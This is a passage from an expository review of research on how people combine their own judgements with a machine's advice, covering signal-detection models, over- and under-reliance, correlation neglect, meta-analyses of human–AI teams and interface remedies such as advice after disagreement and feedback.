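If she instead reports only "no" to an outside rule, the rule can't make the same correction. It gives this "no" the same weight as all her others, although this one is almost certainly right. Suppose her predictions about the professor's evenings are right 70% of the time. The rule then divides the odds that he will go by 2.33 (0.7/0.3), which still leaves a 79% chance of his going.

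A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because anyone can verify it and it nearly settles the question. A doctor who only thought the professor looked tired would have much weaker evidence. If the formula gives odds of 9 to 1 for "yes", she should overrule it only if her own evidence favours "no" by more than 9 to 1.

The ideal weight on the machine's answer therefore changes from case to case. The doctor should rely almost entirely on the equation on an ordinary night, but almost ignore it when the professor has a broken leg. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesises that people instead tend to average the two predictions with the same weight every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Equal weights would give the injured professor a 46% chance of going to the cinema, and would pull the equation's estimate towards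 the doctor's hunches on every other night.

### How much evidence to demand after a yes or a no

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin described how a person could use a machine's yes or no, in what they called the *contingent criterion model*. A criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, explain the model as a sequence in which the machine goes first:

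1. The machine answers yes or no.
2. The person sets her criterion according to that answer, lower after a yes and higher after a no.
3. She weighs her own evidence, and says yes if it exceeds the criterion.

The best criterion depends on how far she can rely on the machine's answer. Let p be the chance of cancer given only the machine's answer. If a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad, she should say yes when her own evidence favours cancer by more than (1 − p) / p to 1.

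For the 100 scans, a "yes" from the program raises the chance of cancer from 50% to 70%. The radiologist should then say yes unless her own evidence favours "healthy" by more than 2.33 to 1 (70 / 30). After a "no" from the program, she should say yes only if her evidence favours cancer by more than 2.33 to 1. She therefore follows the program whenever her own evidence is weaker than the program's answer.

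Her hit rate and false-alarm rate (HR and FAR) now depend on what the program answered. The final rates are averages, weighted by how often the program says yes to each kind of scan:

final HR = HR_program × HR_person|yes + (1 − HR_program) × HR_person|no

final FAR = FAR_program × FAR_person|yes + (1 − FAR_program) × FAR_person|no

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a paper on diagnostic aids, gives formulas for the person's own hit and false-alarm rates. Her criterion is c = log((1 − p) / p) / d′, measured on a scale whose zero is halfway between the averages for healthy and cancerous scans. Her hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and her false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. For a radiologist who is right 80% of the time, d′ is 1.68, and c is −0.50 after a yes from the aid and +0.50 after a no.

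| Program's answer | Cancers she flags | Healthy scans she flags |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 91% | 37% |
| No | 63% | 9% |

The program says yes to 70% of cancers and 30% of healthy scans, so the final rates are:

final HR = 0.70 × 0.91 + 0.30 × 0.63 = 0.83

final FAR = 0.30 × 0.37 + 0.70 × 0.09 = 0.17

She is right on 83 scans instead of 80. She achieves this by going against her first leaning on about 13 scans, and she is right to do so on 8 of them.

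The same method works when one error is worse than the other. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) take a case in which a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The person and the machine each have a d′ of 1, and the machine warns readily, on 79% of signals and 42% of the other cases. On the same kind of scale, the person should say yes above −0.69 when working alone, above −1.32 after a warning and above 0.31 without one. Compared with working alone, adjusting to the warnings in this way still catches 88% of signals but lowers the person's false-alarm rate from 58% to 45%.

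### Trusting the machine too much or too little

The person can set the right criterion only if she knows how accurate the machine is. The next table shows how the radiologist's score changes if she misjudges the accuracy of the program, which is actually right 70% of the time.

| Accuracy she assumes the program has | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% (she ignores it) | 80.0 |
| 55% | 81.2 |
| 70% (correct) | 82.7 |
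| 80% | 81.9 |
| 90% | 78.5 |
| 100% (she always follows it) | 70.0 |

If the program is less accurate than she is, underrating it loses her some of the benefit, but only overrating it badly makes her decisions worse than they would be without it. If the program is more accurate than she is, overrating it reduces her accuracy only a little, while underrating it makes her final decisions less accurate than the program's own.

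Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by how far apart a person sets the two criteria, compared with the ideal distance. When the two judges have very different abilities, only a narrow range of trust produces any gain over the better judge alone. A designer who adds a weak aid to a skilled person's work, or a weak supervisor to a strong machine, therefore takes a risk for a small possible benefit. Even with a useful aid, people typically fall short of the best possible performance, according to *Leaving money on the table* (2025).

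### What a bare yes or no costs

If the machine reports the strength of its evidence, the ideal pair reaches the fused d′ that the square-root formula gives for two independent judges. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best result when the machine gives only a yes or no, and found a formula that comes close to it:

d′ with a yes or no ≈ √(d′human² + d′machine² − 0.3 × d′human × d′machine)

The last term is the loss caused by the missing detail. They assume that the designer has chosen the machine's cut-off to suit the pair, and that the two judges' evidence is independent. The table converts their exact results into accuracy when both states are equally common and both errors are equally serious.

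| Human d′ | Machine d′ | Better judge alone | With a yes or no | With graded advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 69.1% | 74.2% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 86.8% |

When the person and the machine are equally sensitive, advice that is only a yes or no preserves about three quarters of the possible gain from combining their judgements. When the machine is twice as sensitive as the person, such advice preserves only about a quarter, because the person can rarely justify overruling a strong machine without knowing which of its answers were close calls. Graded advice is therefore most valuable when the machine is the better judge.

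The approximation fails for very unequal pairs. If the weaker judge's d′ is less than 30% of the stronger one's, the formula gives a result below that of the stronger judge alone. This can't be right for a person who uses the advice ideally, because she could always ignore the weaker source.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

The contingent criterion model assumes that considering the machine's advice costs nothing. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen dropped that assumption in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They imagine a person who solves 60% of problems alone and has an aid that is right on 70%. She thinks about each piece of advice and accepts half of it, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. When she rejects the advice, she has less time left to solve the problem herself, so her accuracy drops to 40%. Her overall accuracy is:

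0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55

She does worse with the aid than without it, although the aid is better than she is. Accepting all of its advice would have given her 70%.

Now suppose she has some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and accepts 70% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong. Out of 100 problems, she accepts 49 right answers. She rejects 21 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and solves 40% of those 42 problems herself, which adds about 17. Her accuracy is 66%, better than her own 60% but still below the aid's 70%.

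A person who is better at telling the aid's right answers from its wrong ones can be more accurate than either she or the aid would be alone, even if the aid is less accurate than she is. If the aid is right 55% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, she reaches 68% accuracy. Her ability to spot the aid's mistakes helps more here than 15 extra points of accuracy in the aid would.

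These results depend heavily on the drop from 60% to 40%, which Lehner, Mullin and Cohen assumed rather than measured. If considering the advice costs no time, she still solves 60% of the problems on which she rejects it:

| How she accepts advice | Accuracy if rejecting costs time | Accuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Half of it, at random | 55% | 65% |
| 70% of the right advice, 30% of the wrong | 66% | 74% |

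Without the lost time, random acceptance gives the average of her accuracy and the aid's, and no longer makes her worse than she was alone. Moderate discrimination now beats both her alone and the aid. The break-even point in each row is solving 50% of the problems on which she rejects the advice. Above that, random acceptance beats working alone, and moderate discrimination beats the aid.

The loss of time is plausible for someone who must check a long argument before a deadline, but less so for a radiologist who glances at a mark on a screen. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen consider the objection that studying the aid's reasoning might help the person even when she rejects its conclusion. They answer that a designer could show her the analysis without the recommendation, so this benefit does not depend on the advice.

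Lehner, Mullin and Cohen also doubt that people can usually tell good advice from bad. They argue that anyone who assumes this is supposing that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one before even trying the problem. The broken leg example partly answers this objection. The doctor may predict the professor's evenings less well than the equation on average, yet still recognise the night when the equation is wrong. But she needs a reason like the broken leg, and they are right that nobody should assume she has one.

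Their calculation suits problems with many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer, which is right whenever the advice is wrong. The person who accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong would then be right 70% of the time, as often as the aid. To do better than the aid, she must be more than 2.33 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Under the contingent criterion model, a radiologist needs the same ratio of 2.33 to 1 to overrule a program that is right 70% of the time.

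The person could instead predict whether she can solve the problem and ask for advice only if she expects to fail, so she doesn't need to judge the advice. If she predicts her own success or failure correctly 70% of the time, and predicting takes no time, she also reaches 74%.

All of these figures are for a person whose chance of solving a problem is the same whether or not the aid gets it right. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen also try an aid that solves every problem the person can solve and some others. With moderate discrimination, her accuracy is then 67%, compared with 74% without this overlap, leaving the time penalty out of both figures. The overlap therefore lowers her accuracy by about 7 points and leaves her below the aid. They call the effect small because they compare the 67% with an earlier result that includes the time penalty (66%, which they misprint as 68%).

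### Counting the same evidence twice

An advised person, like an outside formula, can count shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a program each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83.1% if the doctor's and the program's errors are independent.

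But suppose the program uses the same test results as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, so the chance of illness is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83% and may treat 15 patients for every one who is ill. Psychologists and economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues built a model of it for estimates of a number, such as the size of a tumour. The person and the machine each average a set of noisy clues, which they call *cues*. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has. An ideal advised person knows λ and discounts the machine's estimate accordingly, so advice never makes her worse. A person who neglects the overlap treats all of the machine's cues as new, and her expected squared error is:

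1/T + 2λτ_A / T²

Here τ_A is the precision of the machine's estimate, which is proportional to the number of cues the machine has. T is the sum of the precisions of the machine's estimate, the person's estimate and the background knowledge anyone would have. The first term is the error she would make if none of the cues overlapped, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

Suppose the person has 10 cues, background knowledge is worth another 10, and she already has two thirds of the machine's cues. Counting 10 cues as a precision of 1, the model gives these errors (lower is better):

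| Machine's cues | Of which she has | Person alone | Machine alone | Advised, double counting | Advised, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

With the weakest machine, double counting makes her do worse than she did alone. With the middle one, she does better than both the machine and her unaided self, despite double counting. With the strongest, she improves on her own estimate but does worse than the machine alone. The ideal person does better than both the machine and the unaided person in every row.

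Amin and colleagues show that when the person has less than half of the machine's cues, advice always improves her estimate, even if she double counts. Above half, a weak machine harms her until its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), where τ₀ and τ_H are the precision of the background knowledge and of the person. In the example, that takes about 7 cues. There is also an upper limit on overlap, beyond which a person who double counts can't beat both herself and the machine:

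λ̄ = ½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

In the example, the limit is 75%. Amin and colleagues conclude that a good enough machine will eventually outperform the advised person, but this follows only if people never learn to allow for the overlap.

Double counting does only modest harm to the estimate. When two thirds of the cues are shared, it never raises the person's error more than about 2% above their error without advice. The larger danger is false confidence. In the rare disease example, a doctor treats a patient only because two sources seem to agree.

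Double counting can also leave a yes-or-no answer unchanged. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions. If the person and the machine are equally capable, the ideal weight on each one's evidence is 1 / (1 + λ). A person who double counts gives each a weight of 1. Both weights are too large by the same factor, so when the two states are equally common and both errors are equally serious, she reaches the same answer as she would with the ideal weights, but with too much confidence.

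The best weighting can change when the two judgements are not equally accurate. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and the machine has half as many cues as she does, four fifths of which she also has. Ideally, she would give the machine's evidence a third of the weight she gives her own, which would raise her accuracy to 80.3%. Giving the two equal weight would lower it to 79.7%.

A person who distrusts the machine may partly correct this mistake by accident. If she double counts but gives the machine's evidence only half weight, she gets back to about 80.3%. Kong and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that more trust is always better. In general, if she multiplies the machine's evidence by a trust factor β, double counting can make her less accurate than she was alone only when the overlap λ is above 1 − β/2. With full trust (β = 1), that threshold is 50%. In the data Kong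 and colleagues analysed, people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of its ideal weight (β = 0.285), which raises the threshold to 86%.

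## What advised people do, and whether presentation changes it

A person who made ideal use of a machine's advice would do at least as well as either the person or the machine alone. Researchers have measured how close people come to this and tried several ways of presenting advice to bring them closer.

### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley used a task simple enough to calculate the ideal exactly. In three experiments, people decided whether blue or orange was more common in images of random dots. The difference was slight, because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. People judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid, whose answer they saw just before each image. The aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.0. The researchers told participants how accurate the aid was and, after every image, whether their own answer was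 right.

The analysis covered 36 people in each experiment. In the first, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". The second left out the number. The third restored the number and added a score, which rose five points for each right answer and fell five for each wrong one.

The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48 in the first experiment, 0.55 in the second and 0.58 in the third. Their accuracy rose from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have reached 93% by copying the aid every time. Neither the number nor the points made a measurable difference.

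Bartlett and McCarley then compared people's d′ with the d′ that each of seven ways of combining the two judgements would have produced. The table shows pooled results from the three experiments.

| Way of combining | How it works | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | Weighs each judge's graded evidence by that judge's d′ | +1.00 |
| Equal weights | Gives both judges' graded evidence the same weight | +0.92 |
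| Ideal contingent criterion | Requires the right amount of evidence after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Either may say yes | Answers "orange" if either judge does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive judge | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | −0.27 |

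These differences imply an average d′ of about 2.2 for people working alone and 2.7 with the aid, compared with 3.7 for the best possible combination. The aid therefore gave people about a third of the possible improvement. Their results fell between those of the two least efficient methods, which both settle disagreements by chance.

People seem to have used the contingent criterion model but adjusted their criterion too little. After "orange" from the aid, they should have lowered it to −1.19 on average, but lowered it only to −0.54. After "blue", they should have raised it to 1.19, but raised it only to 0.60. They probably weren't settling disagreements by chance, because with probability matching they would have followed the aid much more often.

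An account in which each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, anywhere from 0 to 100% depending on the person, fitted the data equally well. Someone who adjusts her criterion overrules the aid when her own evidence is strong, so she has some ability to choose the right moments, unlike someone who follows a fixed share. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the adjusted-criterion account because the fixed-share account assumes that people have no common tendency, but they call for experiments that vary the strength of the evidence to decide between the two.

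In later experiments, people searching simulated X-ray images of luggage fell even further below the ideal than people judging dots, according to *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022). In *Leaving money on the table*, people were furthest from the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is where advice could help most.

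People seem to use advice from other people better than advice from automated aids. McCarley (2020) reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people working with an automated aid whose d′ was 3.

### Too little trust in right answers, too much in wrong ones

Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish two reasons why an advised person may fail to outperform both the machine and an unadvised person. Either combining the two judgements could add too little, or the person relied on the machine in the wrong cases. The first reason doesn't apply to the dot experiments, because the aid's evidence was independent of the person's and the ideal combination was far better than either judgement alone.

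People may be bad at weighing sources by their reliability. The word-recognition experiment, in which people combined others' yes-or-no answers without having seen the original list, partly tests this. In *How efficient are we at fusing decisions?*, Vempaty, Koop and colleagues compared the decisions of 21 such people with those of the Chair–Varshney rule. On their fitted averages, people matched the rule in about 82% of decisions with two sources and 88% with twenty, but individuals varied widely. With five sources, one person matched the rule 54% of the time and another 98%.

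These people had no evidence of their own to defend, and most came fairly close to the rule. This doesn't prove they weighed the sources well, because the rule's answer is obvious when nearly all the sources agree. But it does suggest that arithmetic isn't the only difficulty.

Researchers divide the mistakes people make with advice into *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting right advice. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that the same person can make both. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, first for 84 pairs alone and then for another 84 with the answers of a simulated face recognition system. Carragher and Hancock based the simulation on a real system that had classified every pair correctly, and introduced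 errors on the pairs closest to that system's cut-off.

| System's accuracy | What people knew | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Its accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Its accuracy, and a similarity score for each pair | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Only that it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Its accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
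| 54.8% | Only that it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The accurate systems improved people's decisions by 7 to 10 percentage points, but people always did worse than those systems alone, mostly because of under-reliance. In the first row, the system scored 97.6% and the people it advised scored 83.5%, so they must have rejected correct advice on at least 14 of every 100 pairs. They also showed signs of over-reliance. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, advised people were about 15 points less accurate than people working alone, though the test included only two such pairs.

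People who were better at matching faces benefited no more or less from the system than others. Knowing the system's accuracy made no difference either. Even participants told only that the 54.8%-accurate system was right on most pairs did no worse than before, so they must have noticed that it was unreliable. Steyvers and Kumar describe how people can do this without feedback, by checking the machine on cases where they are sure of the answer.

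Judging a machine's average accuracy is easier than spotting its individual mistakes. In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock gave one group a system that was right on 90.5% of pairs and erred only on the pairs people find easiest, which unaided people get right more than 89% of the time. The group did not beat the system, though Carragher and Hancock had expected it to, since it had only to correct obvious errors and accept everything else. People often left the errors uncorrected, and they overruled many of the system's right answers.

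### When accurate advice doesn't help at all

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists, whereas the people in the earlier experiments had no special training. The radiologists estimated the probability of various medical conditions from chest X-rays. Each of them worked with the X-ray alone, with the program's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The researchers measured the quality of the estimates by their agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

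The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions shifted their estimates towards its own but didn't improve their diagnoses on average, while the clinical history did improve them. With the program's advice, diagnoses improved when its confidence was very high and got worse when its confidence was low. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure and made the diagnoses of confident radiologists worse.

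Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together explained this pattern. The radiologists gave the program's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the two sources as independent, although both drew on the same X-ray. Ignoring this overlap can make diagnoses worse on average, but underweighting alone can't, because even a small adjustment towards useful new evidence is an improvement.

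The two errors don't cancel out. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. After studying an X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance at 30%, and the program also gives 30%. If the program's evidence is entirely new to her, the correct combined figure is 62%. If the program used only the evidence she had already seen, the correct figure is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the evidence as new but gives it half its proper weight arrives at 46%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. Persuading her to trust the program more would improve her estimate in the first case and worsen it in the second.

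### The average over hundreds of comparisons

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They converted the 370 comparisons from these experiments into a common measure, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

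People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average aided person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended strongly on which judge was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. One experiment in the collection shows both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task:

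| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the pattern is arithmetic, as in the seven clinical studies. When the person is more accurate than the AI, any improvement from advice makes the combination better than either alone, but a less accurate person may improve just as much and still do worse than the AI. The overall average of −0.23 therefore depends on how often researchers paired people with an AI that was better than they were.

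The kind of task mattered too. The effect (g) was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The +0.19 was not reliably different from zero and came from only 34 of the 370 comparisons. The loss is therefore well supported for decisions, but the apparent gain for creative work is uncertain and has little bearing on combining two judgements of the same case.

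In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the meta-analysis is evidence about advised decisions, not about other ways of combining human and machine judgements. Results also varied far more than chance would produce, so the average poorly predicts the result for any particular doctor and program. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate the strongest language models and that many used simple classifiers.

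Newer systems haven't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most researchers hadn't tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some errors in the data may remain.

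### What a remedy would have to change

A new way of presenting advice can change how often people accept it, or it can improve their discrimination of advice.

Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A person accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones:

| Change in the person | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 76 |
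| Accepts more advice, with the same discrimination | 95% | 71% | 82 |
| Discriminates better | 95% | 40% | 88 |

Simply accepting more advice raises her score by 6 points because most of the advice is right, but she also accepts 14 of the machine's 20 errors instead of 8. The same change could do harm if the machine were less accurate or if missing its errors had especially serious consequences. Better discrimination between right and wrong advice is safer because it reduces under-reliance without increasing over-reliance.

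### Answering before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to make people answer before they see the advice. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, this made veterinary radiologists accept less advice, whether it was right or wrong, with no sign that they chose better.

In one version of the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists assessed every patient without the program before they assessed any with it. In the other versions, the order varied. They found no effect of order on diagnostic quality, but they designed the comparison to check their method, not to test this remedy.

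### Advice only after a disagreement

A stronger version of this remedy shows people the advice only if it contradicts their first answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested it in one of the three preregistered experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Eighty-six people judged 120 pairs of faces. They judged a third of the pairs alone and a third with the AI's answer on the screen. For the other third, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed, and could then change their minds. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

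Both kinds of advice improved on working alone, with no significant difference between them in overall accuracy. The published shares of each kind of error give a fuller picture:

| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when the AI was right | 94% | 96% |
| Final answer matched the AI when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |
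| Final answer was right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People matched the AI more often in the second arrangement, whether it was right or wrong, but they were about equally good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their discrimination (d′) was about 2.1 when they saw the advice with the faces and 2.0 when they saw it only after a disagreement.

When people disagreed with the AI about a pair, they used its advice selectively, switching to its answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. This raised their accuracy from about 88% for their first answers to 93.2%. But in a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, people had made the same mistake on their own, so there was no disagreement to prompt them to reconsider.

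The final 93.2% was slightly better than the AI's own 92.5%. Across the three experiments, people beat the AI only in this arrangement, but with about 3,400 decisions, the 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

People were more confident in their final answers when they rightly rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake. When they rightly switched to the AI's answer, they were no more confident than when they were wrong. Someone who has already committed to an answer may abandon it for good reason and still feel unsure, which could help explain why people gave up only 59% of the mistakes that the AI pointed out.

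### Advice on request

People could instead decide when they need help. In another of the three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They pressed the key on 27% of the pairs where they had the choice.

Overall accuracy was about the same whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically. When they had to ask, people did slightly worse if the AI was right, because they missed some useful advice, and slightly better if it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they were undecided, and so had little reason to reject the advice.

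Giving advice only on request reduced people's overall dependence on the AI but did not clearly improve their discrimination. It could still be worthwhile where each piece of advice takes time or money, since people did about as well while looking at about a quarter of the advice.

### Showing how confident the machine is

In theory, graded advice helps more than a bare yes or no. Participants in the dot experiments could have followed a simple rule of accepting the aid's advice when its number was high and trusting themselves otherwise. But the aid helped them no more with the number than without it. Bartlett and McCarley think participants may have ignored the number to save effort.

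Carragher and Hancock found much the same with faces. In one experiment, the system gave each pair of faces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and judged pairs scoring above 0.5 to be the same person. The two pairs it got wrong scored 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the cut-off than any pair it got right. A participant who had learned to doubt scores near 0.5 could have caught both errors. People who saw the scores did somewhat better than those who saw only the system's answer, but the difference was not significant.

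People might use a score better if they saw it only when they wanted it. In the remaining experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but on half of the pairs they had to press a key to see its similarity rating. They asked for the rating on 20% of the pairs where the AI was wrong and 12% of those where it was right. This suggests they had some idea which answers to doubt.

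But seeing the rating didn't help them settle the doubt. People who asked for it followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, they were less accurate than when the rating appeared automatically. This may partly be because they asked about harder pairs. Compared with the previous experiment, people did better when they could request the AI's answer than when they could request only its rating.

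Displayed confidence can improve discrimination, but it doesn't do so reliably. Bartlett and McCarley cite several older studies in which people did better with graded alarms than with simple ones, and others that found no benefit. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments in which people took account of their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall accuracy, and came close to the best possible strategy. Participants made many decisions about whether to rely on the AI, which gave them a chance to learn what its confidence meant. In the 2024 meta-analysis, displayed confidence had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together.

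A machine's overall accuracy is a different kind of information because it is the same for every case. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 people that they were working with three AI systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. In fact, one system gave all the answers, and it was right on about 93% of pairs.

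People followed the "70%" system less often than the "95%" one. This lowered their odds of a right answer by 17% when the system was right, and raised them by about 44% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, because the system was right far more often than it was wrong. The stated figure changed how much people relied on the AI, but gave them no way to tell which of its answers were wrong. Hiding the figure made people more likely to catch the system's errors, with no significant loss when it was right, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the "95%" label.

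### Explanations and feedback

An explanation could help people tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones if it exposed the machine's mistakes. For example, a doctor who sees that a program based its diagnosis on a smudge in the image has good reason to reject it. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Kokje and colleagues reviewed the research and found that explanations improved decisions in some studies, made no difference in others and increased over-reliance in others. In one study they cite, people who asked for explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers but did not reject more of its wrong ones.

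The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI explained its answers. The explanations could have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but people who just trusted an accurate AI more would also improve. To tell which happened, researchers would have to report how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

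Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that explanations need feedback to be useful. People can't learn which explanations accompany wrong answers unless they find out which answers were wrong. The researchers reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case.

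| | Comparisons | g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The large contrast suggests that explanations help under some conditions, which the average hides. But the positive estimate comes from few comparisons, and the true effect could be zero. None of the studies assigned feedback to some people and not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues added each of the other factors from the meta-analysis to their calculation, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They agree that only an experiment that varies feedback directly can show that feedback is the cause.

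They also examined three studies that had published each participant's answers in order. People learned to side with a better-performing AI over time, but only when the task contained signals they could use to decide when to do so. This fits the comparison of studies, in which feedback made no clear difference where the AI gave no explanations.

Feedback alone is not enough. Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and they still did worse than the aid. Feedback can also lead people to rely too much on the machine if it makes no mistakes while they are learning. In an earlier face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues describe, people received feedback during a round in which all the AI's answers were right. Afterwards they relied on the AI more and made more errors when its answers were wrong.

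## Both arrangements tested on the same cases

Advised people often do worse than the machine that advises them, but that doesn't prove an outside rule would do better. A fair test compares both arrangements on the same cases, with the same machine. Berger and colleagues ran such a test with the tie-break rule, in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the machine disagree.

The researchers used ten existing datasets that recorded how people judged the same cases with and without a machine's advice. The data contain 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. As in their test on six datasets, they simulated the tie-break rule from the answers of people who had judged alone. For the advised decisions, they used the answers people gave after seeing the advice.

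The tie-break rule was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets. The last column shows the share of cases that needed a second person, divided by the gain in accuracy.

| Task | Machine alone | Tie-break rule's lead over advised people | Cases needing a second person | Extra judgements per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 points | 49% | 7 |
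| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% | 7 |
| Deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion | 83% | 4.7 | 35% | 7 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% | 9 |
| Diagnosing melanoma | 80% | 3.3 | 33% | 10 |
| Judging news headlines true or false | 52% | 3.0 | 48% | 16 |
| Classifying colon lesions, expert endoscopists | 79% | 2.2 | 20% | 9 |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 2.2 | 22% | 10 |
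| Classifying colon lesions, less experienced endoscopists | 79% | 1.1 | 25% | 22 |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 0.3 | 30% | about 110 |

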